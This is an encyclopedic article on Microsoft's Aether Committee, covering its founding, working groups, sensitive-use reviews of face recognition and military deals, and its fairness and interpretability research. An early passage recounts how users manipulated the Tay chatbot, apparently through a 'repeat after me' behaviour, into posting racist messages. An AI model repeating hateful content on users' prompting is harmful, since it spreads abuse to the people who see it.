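# Microsoft's Aether Committee

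## How the committee was set up and what it is for

The Aether Committee is an internal Microsoft body that advises the company's leadership on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its members include researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff from across the company. Its chair is Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who became Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The name originally stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research" and now stands for "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research". The committee makes recommendations but does not write binding policy, and the company's senior executives make the final decision on hard cases. Because the committee deliberates in private, most of what outsiders know about its origins comes from Microsoft or the committee's founders.

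### From Tay to a committee

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that its research and Bing divisions had built to hold conversations on Twitter and learn from them. Users soon discovered that Tay would repeat what they told it to. Within days they had it posting racist and other hateful messages, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. According to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, it is still unclear whether Microsoft built in the "repeat after me" function or Tay learned it. Either way, Microsoft had not prepared for hostile users. In *Tay*, Lee of the BBC quoted the Microsoft executive in charge as taking "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

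By the end of June Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was asking for rules. When an interviewer at the Aspen Ideas Festival asked him whether AI would eliminate jobs, he answered, "The real thing we need are guidelines for the creators of AI" (Huddleston and Murray, 2016, in *CEO Daily*). At about the same time he published an essay in Slate, "The Partnership of the Future", which ASU News' *In the news* (2016) summarised as a framework for relations between humans and AI. In the passages quoted in 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard against bias'*, he wrote that AI should respect human dignity and guard against bias, that people should be able to undo unintended harm done by an algorithm, and that designers should plan for "the expected and the unexpected".

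Tay was probably one of several reasons Microsoft set up Aether. IT Pro presents Tay as leading directly to the essay and then to Aether, describing it as a wake-up call for a company that until then had few internal controls on AI. The timing fits, but Horvitz leaves Tay out of his own history of the committee. Microsoft also had other reasons to worry in 2016, when the press was running many stories about biased image searches and the narrow range of people who design AI.

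Microsoft has published two dates for the committee's start, 2016 and 2017. According to Eric Horvitz's *Aether Committee*, a history on his own website, he and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, though he later calls 2017 its first year. A Microsoft research page also puts the committee's "inception" in 2016, and the company's 2020 fact sheet, *Our approach to responsible AI*, gives the same year. Another Microsoft corporate page dates the launch to 2017, as does MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*. The statement closest to the events is in a blog post from the summer of 2017, *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, where Horvitz (2017) wrote that Microsoft had "recently announced" the formation of an Aether advisory panel.

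The simplest explanation for the two dates is that the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and that it began work and became public in 2017, though this is an inference. All the statements supporting 2016 date from 2020 or later, and the earlier year suits Microsoft's claim that it led the industry on AI principles. The safer date for the start of the committee's work is 2017.

### The founders and their sponsors

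Accounts also differ on who established Aether. When he reorganised the company's engineering teams in March 2018, Nadella (2018) told staff in *Satya Nadella email to employees* that Harry Shum and Brad Smith had established it, and did not mention Horvitz. Horvitz names himself and Smith, but not Shum. In a June 2022 slide deck, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, Horvitz (2022) quoted Nadella's sentence but replaced the two names with a bracketed "we".

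The three men's positions partly explain this. Shum ran AI + Research, one of Microsoft's three engineering groups after the reorganisation, and Smith was also chief legal officer. Together they could commit engineers and lawyers, which a research director could not do alone. Horvitz, then a technical fellow and a director at Microsoft Research, chaired the committee and became its public face. Smith is a founder in every account, and it is reasonable to treat him and Shum as the executives who authorised Aether and Horvitz as the person who built and ran it.

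Shum left Microsoft in early 2020. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, later served as an executive sponsor alongside Smith. The two now lead the Responsible AI Council, the executive forum that oversees the company's whole responsible AI programme.

Outside Microsoft, Horvitz was founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and other companies work on best practices with civil society groups. In a statement the partnership published, he said he was especially pleased that people from ethics, law and policy were taking part, and he described Aether as drawing on the same fields. His 2022 slides set out four kinds of governance: self-regulation by companies, standards from professional bodies, national legislation, and international agreements up to treaties. He concluded that the speed of AI development called for several of them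 at once. A year later, Microsoft's *Governing AI* supported government licences for developing or deploying highly capable models, and for the data centres that run them. That was a corporate position under Smith's name, so it isn't evidence of what Aether advised.

### Members, working groups and the route to the top

In his 2017 post, Horvitz wrote that the panel had representatives from every division of the company. Its job was to advise Nadella and the senior leadership team on research, engineering and the release of AI products, and to spot abuses before they began. In his email, Nadella described a more executive body, made up of senior leaders who would draw up internal policies in advance and work out how to respond to specific issues. IT Pro reported that by 2020 the members included people from sales and from the office of Microsoft's chief economist, as well as engineers and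 researchers.

The most complete outside account of the early structure is a 2020 case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, she counted seven working groups and about 23 members from the major departments. Wright also describes an "Ask-AETHER" line that employees in any department could use to raise concerns about AI. The committee wrote reports on these concerns for senior management. Newman drew partly on an interview with Horvitz, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, so her information was not wholly independent of the company.

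Most of the detailed work happened in the working groups, each co-chaired by specialists in its subject. In the 2020 fact sheet Microsoft listed six, one fewer than Newman:

- Sensitive uses, which proposed criteria for deciding when an AI project needs special review before release, and then ran the reviews.
- Bias and fairness, on how systems treat different groups of people and how developers can detect and correct unequal treatment.
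- Intelligibility and explanation, on making an AI system's reasoning and recommendations understandable to the people who rely on them.
- Reliability and safety, on how systems fail and how to keep failures from doing harm.
- Human-AI interaction, on the design of systems that people work with directly.
- Engineering best practices, on turning all of this into habits for product teams.

Besides writing memos, the groups published research and released software tools. Microsoft's fact sheet also lists organising, planning and engineering among their tasks.

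Eric Horvitz describes how Aether escalated difficult cases in its early years. The sensitive uses group first discussed the case and compared it with earlier decisions. If the case was new or hard, the group presented it to the main committee, which commented and refined the analysis. If questions remained, Aether took a summary to the senior leadership team, often with several options and their tradeoffs, and the executives decided. In a training module for other organisations, Microsoft confirms that the senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel AI matters.

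### The six principles

In January 2018 Microsoft published a short book, *The Future Computed*, with a foreword by Smith and Shum. It described digital assistants that would manage people's schedules and drive their cars by 2038, and discussed how society should govern such technology. Its lasting contribution was a list of six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

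Microsoft states on one page that it launched Aether partly to "help craft" the principles it adopted in 2018, and Horvitz also claims a part in developing and refining them. But the 2020 fact sheet traces them to an earlier set from 2016, and three of the six (fairness, inclusiveness and accountability) have clear forerunners in Nadella's Slate essay. Aether therefore seems to have revised a list whose main ideas the chief executive had already made public. Neither Microsoft nor Horvitz identifies any particular principle or wording as the committee's.

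Smith gives his own account in *Tools and Weapons* (Penguin Random House), written with Carol Ann Browne. According to a review by AI and Faith, he describes how Microsoft arrived at the principles. The book is an insider's account, and its publisher markets it that way. Because Smith co-founded the committee and was answerable for its success, he is a good source on what the leadership intended, but not on whether the arrangements worked.

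Microsoft was still far from turning its principles into a procedure. Asked about the fairness of algorithms already deciding on loans and parole, Shum conceded in Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018) that existing systems contained a lot of bias and that nobody yet had the solution. He said Microsoft would ideally refuse to ship an AI system until it had passed tests for bias, as it already did with accessibility tests, but "we're not there yet." As an advisory body, the committee could recommend such tests but could not make product teams run them.

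### The Office of Responsible AI takes over the rules

Microsoft first added staff. In May 2018 Tim O'Brien, a long-serving manager, took up a full-time post in AI policy and ethics, working with Smith's legal team and reporting in part to Horvitz. MIT Sloan Management Review describes his job as mostly advocacy, including speeches, customer meetings and research on how attitudes to technology differ between countries. O'Brien expected company policies to follow.

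Eric Horvitz says the Office of Responsible AI was founded in 2019 and credits Aether with helping to form it. IT Pro dates the founding to 2018, but according to the same article, the office's head, Natasha Crampton, has held the post since July 2019, which fits Horvitz's date better. Crampton was previously Aether's chief counsel and is now chief responsible AI officer.

Horvitz says that Aether "helped to spawn" the new office, and that Microsoft then moved several of the committee's functions there and made them more formal. IT Pro says more bluntly that Aether was a non-binding body promoting rather vague principles, that it had no power to create or enforce policy, and that its limits soon became clear. These two explanations of why Microsoft needed the office are compatible, because a committee of people with other full-time duties can work out what a fair review looks like, but someone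 has to run the reviews every week and chase the teams that have not applied. Crampton told IT Pro that her office was the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory function.

The new office had four functions, which Microsoft set out in its fact sheet:

- writing the company's internal rules on AI and assigning responsibility for them
- helping staff, customers and partners to adopt the practices
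- managing the review of sensitive uses
- working on public policy, meaning laws, norms and standards outside the company

Of these, the sensitive-use reviews were the biggest loss to Aether, because they were the one process in which its experts could delay a particular product or sale while they examined it. The office now runs these reviews. Aether still advises the senior leadership, the office and engineering teams on problems for which Microsoft does not yet have rules, and it organises longer projects on them. These projects include Laser studies, in which experts from several parts of the company spend weeks or months on a new and possibly disruptive AI technology and report to senior leadership.

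The division between the two bodies is less clear in practice. According to Microsoft's training module, the working groups' findings still inform new policies and decisions to refuse or limit a sensitive use. In 2025 the office also started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine frontier capabilities that existing policy does not cover, which is close to the work Aether had kept for itself.

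### The Responsible AI Standard

The office's main tool is the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the six principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft produced the first version in 2019 and piloted it with a limited number of teams. In spring 2020, Crampton told IT Pro that the pilot had been running for nearly five months and that she expected the whole company to be using the Standard during 2021.

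A second version of the Standard followed in 2022 and shows how Microsoft turned its principles into rules. Horvitz's slides from that June list the goals under each principle. Fairness has three: a system should work comparably well for different groups, it should not distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and it should avoid stereotyping, demeaning or erasing people. Accountability includes assessing a system's impact and keeping it under human control. For security and accessibility, the Standard relied largely on rules that Microsoft already had. The Standard also links its rules to the reviews by requiring teams to fill in an impact assessment, report any sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI, and check their systems against the definitions again at least once a year.

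Generative AI then advanced beyond what the Standard covered, so Microsoft added requirements for it in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued further guidance on topics such as AI systems with lasting memory and agents that operate a computer by themselves. In 2026 it rebuilt the whole Standard. Mitchell (2026) reported the revision in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* at the start of September, when Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

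The new Standard has a chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, one for other companies' AI that Microsoft deploys. It also distinguishes between models, platform services that developers build on, and finished applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that some core requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios and can change as capabilities change. For example, a team working on a system with strong hacking abilities faces some of the strictest measures.

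Aether's contribution to this work is hard to measure. Eric Horvitz writes that the office's staff wrote the Standard "working closely with Aether experts", but doesn't say which experts, which version or which provisions. In its account of the 2026 rebuild, Microsoft credits more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, across research, engineering, policy, security and product development, but does not mention Aether. Committee members may well have been among those employees, counted under their ordinary teams.

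## Reviews of sensitive uses and the deals Microsoft turned down

Aether came closest to Microsoft's sales through its reviews of sensitive uses. Its working group on the subject proposed three criteria for these reviews in 2017, and Microsoft still uses them. As Eric Horvitz sets them out, a new product or service is a sensitive use if there is a significant probability that its use or misuse will do one of the following:

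- Cause a person significant physical or psychological injury.
- Harm a person's legal position or life opportunities. This covers immigration and marital status, treatment by the criminal justice system, and access to credit, education, jobs, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare benefits.
- Restrict or undermine a person's human rights, among them privacy, equal protection of the law, and the freedoms of movement, expression and peaceful assembly.

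A project that meets one of the criteria goes to a review, which can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. The criteria include misuse, so a team can't avoid review just because it designed the product for something harmless.

Horvitz calls the definition "remarkably stable". The three subjects have stayed the same, but Microsoft has worded the one on life opportunities in different ways. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a unit of Microsoft's training material for other organisations, describes it as the "denial of consequential services", such as a loan, a home or medical care. Horvitz also spoke of denying resources and services in a 2018 talk. This wording could exclude a system that decides which patients see a doctor first, which may deny nobody treatment but still affects their prospects. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) uses the broader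 wording and gives systems that prioritise access to healthcare as an example. The report's other examples are safety alerts in industrial workplaces and computer vision in public spaces, which could discourage people from assembling.

Microsoft has also recommended the approach to legislators. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a company witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that general triggers like these were useful for finding high-risk systems. The witness wanted lawmakers to add specific examples, such as education and employment, and to revise those examples over time.

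### From referral to decision

When Aether ran the reviews, a project that met the criteria went to a committee with members from several fields. The members studied how the system might fail, how people might use it and who might be harmed, and they compared it with earlier cases. They then wrote guidance for the product team and, if the case raised a wider question, for the company. New or difficult cases went to the full Aether committee and, if questions remained, to senior leadership with a set of options. Each decision became a precedent, so the early cases probably influenced much more than the products concerned.

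The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, put a more formal procedure in front of the experts. Microsoft's training unit describes it in three stages:

1. **Identification.** An employee who thinks a project meets one of the criteria reports it through a central tool. Microsoft trains both engineers and salespeople to do this.
2. **Assessment.** The report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", who gathers the facts with the office and the project team, assesses the likely effects on individuals and society, and looks for guidance from similar cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to Aether's sensitive uses working group.
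3. **Mitigation.** The working group recommends how to deal with the risks. It can still pass the case up to the full committee. The Champ and the office then advise the project team on technical safeguards, staff training, a narrower project or, sometimes, dropping it.

The main change for Aether was that it no longer saw every case. If the Champ and the office found a good enough precedent, they could settle a case without the working group. Microsoft's most recent account of the reviews, in its 2026 report, describes them as the office's work with product engineers and the teams that build systems for customers. That account no longer mentions Aether, though the working group may still hear hard cases.

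Both versions depend on someone reporting the project, and that person may be a salesperson who wants the deal to go through. The Champs come from the engineering and sales teams and serve alongside their full-time jobs, so they are not independent inspectors either. They are supposed to focus, in Microsoft's words, on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". Microsoft has tried to make reporting depend less on individual conscience. In March 2019 Harry Shum said that an ethics review would "very soon" join the standard checks on products before launch, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants and civil society seek to institutionalize AI ethics*. The second version of the Responsible AI Standard later required teams to answer the question in writing.

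### A face recognition case

The training unit also contains the fullest public account of a single review. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system with three uses: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three through the central tool. The Champ assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and they decided to send all three to Aether's working group.

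The working group treated each use separately. It decided that Microsoft should not support using the system in traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the practices around it were mature enough to limit the harm when the system made a mistake. Microsoft explained the problem to the agency, which chose not to pursue that use. For the two prison uses, the group agreed to a proof of concept, provided that people kept appropriate control over the system, the agency and Microsoft exchanged feedback, and the agency trained its staff. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else.

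Microsoft's account mixes two uses of face recognition. Verification compares a face with the record of the person someone claims to be. Identification searches a whole database for a match, which gives the system many more chances to pick the wrong person. Microsoft describes the original request as checking drivers' identities, but says the working group rejected a search for "persons of interest". Identification is much more dangerous at the roadside, where lighting and camera angles vary and a false match can lead to an arrest. Microsoft adds that studies have found more mistaken identities among women and minorities. In a prison, the population is known and the setting is controlled, so errors should be rarer and easier to correct, although prisoners have little freedom to refuse.

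This is good evidence that Aether's experts could split up a customer's request and stop part of it. But Microsoft chose the case as a teaching example, and it does not give a date, name the customer, or report whether the prison system worked or whether the agency kept to the conditions.

### The evidence for refusals

Horvitz made the first public statement about lost business in April 2018, at a conference on ethics and AI at Carnegie Mellon University. "Significant sales have been cut off," he said, according to GeekWire, adding that other contracts contained written limits on use. One barred a customer from using pattern recognition for face recognition or similar predictions. He attributed these outcomes to the committee but named no customer. When GeekWire asked for details, Microsoft replied with a general description of Aether and did not confirm or deny the lost sales.

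CIO Dive reported from the same talk that Microsoft had ended sales to potential customers who violated its human rights commitments, and later updated its article to clarify Horvitz's remarks. The word "potential" suggests that Microsoft turned down at least some of these deals before signing a contract, rather than breaking an existing one. Nobody outside the company could check how large the deals were. George Brostoff, chief executive of the face recognition firm SensibleVision, pointed out that year that Aether had not published any guidance on face recognition, according to a 2019 article in Biometric Update.

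Three months after Horvitz's talk, Brad Smith gave it some support in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a long post calling for government regulation. He wrote that the company was moving more cautiously on face recognition contracts "based in part on input from the Aether Committee", and that this had led it to turn down some customers where it saw greater risks to human rights. Smith wrote this while the committee was still running the reviews, and he was in a position to know. It is the clearest statement by a Microsoft executive other than Horvitz that Aether's advice lost the company business, though "in part" means that lawyers, public pressure and commercial judgement may also have influenced the decisions.

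Smith gave examples at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. Reuters reported them in an article that VOA carried as *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*. The evidence that Aether was involved varies by example.

The first was a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," Smith said. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities disproportionately often because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Reuters did not mention Aether. But Adobe's *The building blocks of Microsoft’s responsible AI program* (2021), a guest post written by Microsoft, credits the sensitive uses review with helping the company decide that a California police department's plan was premature. It says the review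 also helped persuade Microsoft to call for regulation in 2018. If that order of events is right, the review took place before the Office of Responsible AI existed, when Aether was in charge. This makes the California case the best-documented refusal in which Aether probably played a part.

The second customer wanted cameras with face recognition across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political liberty, classed as not free. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly there. Such a restriction falls under the human rights criterion, but no source shows that Aether considered the request.

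Microsoft accepted the third, from an American prison, because the setting was limited and Smith's colleagues expected the system to make the prison safer. According to VentureBeat, Jessica Cussins Newman's 2020 case study discusses Aether's role in setting policy on face recognition in a federal prison, which may be the prison Smith meant.

Microsoft doesn't say that the training case and the others are the same story, though they closely resemble each other. In the training case a single agency asks for both uses, whereas a local police department does not run a federal prison. The training case also involves the Office of Responsible AI, which was set up after the California refusal, according to Microsoft's chronology. It may therefore be a later case, or an early one retold with the later procedure.

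Some reviews ended in restrictions instead of a refusal. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice software could imitate a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people who had lost their speech, but someone could also use it to fake a politician's voice. In Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), another Reuters report, Natasha Crampton said the sensitive uses panel had debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith. Microsoft released it fully in February 2021, on condition that the company verify the speaker's consent and that a team with trained Champs approve each purchase. The length of the debate suggests that it began under Aether and ended under the new office. It is also some evidence that the reviewers could delay a finished product for a long time.

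Microsoft later set broader limits on face analysis, with less evidence that Aether was involved. In June 2020 Smith said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law on it, grounded in human rights. IBM and Amazon had already acted (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Before the announcement, Microsoft had turned down particular police uses but had not ruled out selling to police. Aether's earlier cases may have contributed to the change, but the timing suggests that events outside the company mattered at least as much.

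In 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools that infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the change to Microsoft's new Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft had been selling emotion recognition to governments and businesses since at least 2018. Google had already held back new services of this kind in 2020, according to Euronews, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings.

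### Contracts that Microsoft kept

Microsoft's employees and outside critics have mostly objected to deals that went ahead. One of the first disputes was over its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January 2018 Microsoft published a marketing post about that work, including a sentence on how ICE might use face recognition. The post spread widely that June, during the uproar over migrant children being separated from their parents at the border, and some people called on Microsoft to cancel the contract.

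Smith replied in the same July post where he credited Aether. He said the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management, not face recognition, and that Microsoft had not worked on any project connected with separating families. He did not say that Aether had examined the contract, and no other source shows that it did. If his description was accurate, Aether had little to examine, because the criteria apply to AI, and even a highly controversial agency can buy ordinary software without triggering a review.

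Smith also conceded that Microsoft found it harder to control customers who build their own face recognition on its computing infrastructure than those who buy a complete service. This is a serious gap in any review of AI sales, because a customer who is denied the finished system might still be able to rent the computers and build one.

In an October 2019 letter, employees again objected to work for ICE, demanding that Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software projects, cancel a GitHub contract with the agency. Fortune (2019) reported that the letter's organisers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation and that Microsoft had no immediate comment. There is no sign of a referral to Aether in this case either.

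In October 2018 a group describing themselves as Microsoft employees published a letter opposing the company's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. They argued that under the company's own book on AI, *The Future Computed*, its ethics committee should review the project, according to CRN's *Employees To Microsoft*. Packt Hub identifies the committee as Aether. But the group had little faith in the committee and complained of "an opaque ethics body that arbitrates moral decisions", as quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. Microsoft answered that it had already submitted its bid and could not verify that the letter was authentic. It did not say whether Aether had seen the bid.

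Two weeks later Smith explained the company's position in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He argued that the armed forces should have the country's best technology and said Microsoft would speak out about the ethics of AI in war. Employees who objected could ask to work on something else. He told critics that leaving the market would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about responsible use, as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018). Once the company's president had publicly committed to working with the military, an advisory committee had little room to oppose a military contract on principle, though it could still have recommended limits on what a system did.

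In November 2018 Microsoft won a US Army contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset, which lays digital images over the wearer's view, for training and combat. The Army wanted to give soldiers "increased lethality, mobility, and situational awareness". In February 2019 employees protested in a letter to Satya Nadella and Smith. Gizmodo published the full letter and reported that, according to one organiser, more than 50 of Microsoft's roughly 130,000 employees had signed it. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, to stop developing weapons and publish a policy saying so, and to appoint an independent ethics board with enforcement powers.

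They wrote that Aether's review process was "opaque to Microsoft workers, and clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development". They also rejected the offer of a transfer to other work. Engineers who had built HoloLens for surgeons and architects had no way of knowing that the Army would later use it, so they could not have moved in time.

Microsoft replied that it had considered the matter carefully, had explained its view in the October post, and remained committed to supplying the Defense Department. The full statement, in GeekWire's report on the letter, does not mention Aether. The company declined to comment when Gizmodo asked how the committee operated.

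The employees were right about the opacity. Their second charge is harder to judge. Microsoft's training material gives life-or-death military decisions as an example of a sensitive use, so AI functions in a combat headset would seem to qualify. Aether did not prevent the work, but no source shows that it reviewed the contract. It could have approved the headset, recommended against it and been overruled, or never received the case. None of the six principles rules out weapons, so even a strict review might not have ended in refusal.

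VentureBeat reports Newman's finding that Aether did help write internal policy on Defense Department contracts, but this does not connect the committee to any particular contract. The HoloLens work expanded into a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for as many as 121,500 headsets. By spring 2022 the agreement was in trouble for more practical reasons, and the Army said it might spend less than half the maximum, according to Fortune (2022).

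The demand for an independent board addressed a weakness that better internal procedure can't fix. Aether's members work for the company whose deals they assess, and they report to the executives who want to make those deals. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but that he did not think this was realistic. Microsoft's disclosures were limited even by the standards of company committees. Google told Reuters that about 20 members of a named committee had voted unanimously in October 2020 against building a credit-scoring system for a financial firm, and that it then stopped taking similar deals. Microsoft has never published a comparable account of a vote in Aether.

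### What the case counts measure

Microsoft now publishes the number of reviews. It reported in 2026 that it had received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. That latest year accounts for almost a quarter of the total and is roughly twice the yearly average before that.

More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents that operate a computer, other agentic systems, or autonomy in office software. Nearly 30%, or about 130 cases, involved systems built for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. The breakdown has no figure for police forces, armies or immigration agencies, the customers behind the disputes described here.

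These numbers are evidence that teams use the process on a substantial scale. Most cases now involve Microsoft's own products, and only a minority involve the kind of customer deal that made Aether's early reputation. But a rising count could mean either that employees have become better at reporting sensitive projects or that Microsoft is building more AI. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many projects met the criteria but never reached a reviewer.

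Microsoft does not give the number of refusals or conditional approvals alongside the counts. Refusals would also need careful definition. In the training case, the working group accepted two uses and rejected a third, which the customer itself then withdrew. That case could count as a refusal, a partial approval or neither. The counts also start in 2019, so they leave out most of the period when Aether ran the reviews, including the sales that Horvitz said Microsoft had lost.

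## Studies and tools from the working groups

Aether's working groups also produced research and software, and outsiders can check much of it because the papers and code are public. It is harder to tell how much of this work belongs to Aether, because many members of the groups were Microsoft researchers, who publish papers as part of their ordinary jobs. A member's name on a paper is therefore weak evidence that Aether commissioned it. In an overview of the company's research on responsible AI, Amershi, Kamar and colleagues credit the committee with having "supported and coordinated" several projects. In a note on a yearly review that Aether compiled, Microsoft said that every paper had authors who took part in Aether, but that the research extended beyond the committee.

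### Guidelines for human-AI interaction

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced two decades of advice on designing products that use AI to 18 rules. The usual rules of software design are meant for programs that behave consistently, which AI programs often don't, because they predict what the user wants, make mistakes and change as they learn.

The team began with 168 candidate guidelines from industry, press articles and research papers. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped the ones that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of each in 13 products, and the team merged, split or removed guidelines that overlapped or that nobody could observe in an interface, leaving 18.

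For the main test, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers. Each examined one AI feature of a product they knew, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The test covered 20 popular products, two of them Microsoft's. After removing duplicates and correcting misunderstandings, the team had 313 cases of a product following a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. The team then reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

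One guideline is to make clear how well the system can do what it can do. A music service followed it by introducing songs with "we think you'll like", which signals that the recommendation is a guess. A navigation app broke it by estimating journey times without indicating their accuracy. Another guideline is to make clear why the system did what it did. One navigation app followed it by labelling its suggested route as the fastest, while another broke it by calling its suggestion only the "best route". This guideline was among the most frequently violated, even though researchers had been working on explanations for years.

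Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social bias the least clear. One participant saw nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a bias, but another who tested the same product objected that its default female voice fitted the stereotype of a female secretary. Amershi and colleagues suggested that teams may need a diverse group of evaluators to apply these two guidelines well.

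The study is good evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but it did not test whether following them makes a product better for its users. A later case study, described in Microsoft's *Advancing transparency*, provides a little evidence on that. Researchers used existing guidelines of this kind to add visual explanations to an AI system, and business experts made better recommendations with it. But the experts put a lot of trust in the system's output whether or not they understood AI.

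Microsoft built the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit around the 18 guidelines. According to *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a Microsoft web page for designers, the toolkit includes a library of examples and design patterns, and a workbook that helps teams decide which guidelines to put first. Teams use the HAX Playbook to work out early, at low cost, what errors a system is likely to make and how the product should respond, so that a mistake does not ruin the user's experience.

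The 2019 paper does not mention Aether in its main text or acknowledgments. Its first author, Saleema Amershi, has co-chaired Aether's working group on the subject, and Eric Horvitz is a co-author. Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles that Horvitz published in 1999, so this line of research is much older than the committee.

### Fairness

By 2020 many organisations had published principles for AI, but product teams struggled to act on them. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) tried to design a fairness checklist with the people who would have to use it. Checklists had gone wrong in other industries, where airline pilots had misused their pre-flight checklists, with disastrous results, and surgeons had at first refused to use theirs.

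The researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in two rounds of workshops. Participants marked the items that would be easy or difficult for their teams and suggested changes, and the researchers revised the list after each round.

Participants said the obstacles to fairness work came mostly from the way their companies ran. The work depended on a few people who cared about it, and companies rewarded speed. "I get paid to go fast," one participant said. People who raised concerns worried about being seen as troublemakers and about their careers. Many participants wanted a formal process because it would make raising a problem part of the job. But some feared that a checklist would reduce fairness to box-ticking, and that teams would game any item with a numerical target.

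The finished list, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, has six stages (envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve) and sets no numerical thresholds. At the first stage, a team considers whether the system should exist, consults the people it would affect, and raises potential harms from sensitive uses with the company's leadership. At the last stage, the team monitors fairness after release. Participants expected the consultation and the monitoring to be particularly difficult. According to its introduction, completing every item on the checklist will not guarantee fairness.

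The 2020 study did not measure whether the checklist made any product fairer, but the researchers planned pilot studies with product teams. In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work, because a general-purpose checklist can be too vague to use.

Madaio was an intern at Microsoft Research during the original study, and his three co-authors worked there. They thank past and present members of Aether's bias and fairness group for helpful conversations. The study is more clearly connected to Aether than the interaction guidelines are, though the connection amounts to advice.

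Fairlearn, an open-source software package, covers the part of fairness that developers can measure. It compares a system's results for different groups and helps developers reduce the differences. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. With Fairlearn, a developer could train a new model that keeps the gap under 5 points, say, while losing as little accuracy as possible.

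The gap alone does not show whether the model is unfair. Suppose 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan, and the model approves exactly those people. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, so the two groups are equal by that measure. If the lender instead approved 50 people in each group, it would have to refuse ten people in group A who would repay and approve ten in group B who would not. But group B's lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination in pay or lending, and a lender might reasonably not want to pass that on.

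The software can't choose between these measures, so someone has to. Amershi and colleagues concede in their overview that teams with tight deadlines can easily overlook fairness even when they have a precise tool. They credit Fairlearn to Microsoft researchers working with the company's Azure machine learning group, and do not name Aether as its maker.

### Readable models and what people do with them

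A doctor who relies on an AI model needs some way to notice when it is wrong. Developers can give the doctor a model that is simple enough to read, or use a second method to explain a model that isn't. InterpretML, another open-source package from Microsoft researchers, supports both approaches. One of its readable models is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

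score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(temperature) + …

If the model predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, a doctor can look at the curve f₁ on its own to see how much the score rises between the ages of 60 and 80. The model converts the total score into a probability. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, for example if blood pressure matters more in older patients, but these are harder to read. In a deep neural network, age has no single curve, because its effect can depend on all the other inputs.

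Readable curves also make a model easier to correct. According to Microsoft, its researchers and their collaborators developed GAM Changer, which lets physicians edit models of pneumonia and sepsis risk when a curve conflicts with their clinical knowledge. The company also says its readable models are now as accurate as earlier opaque ones.

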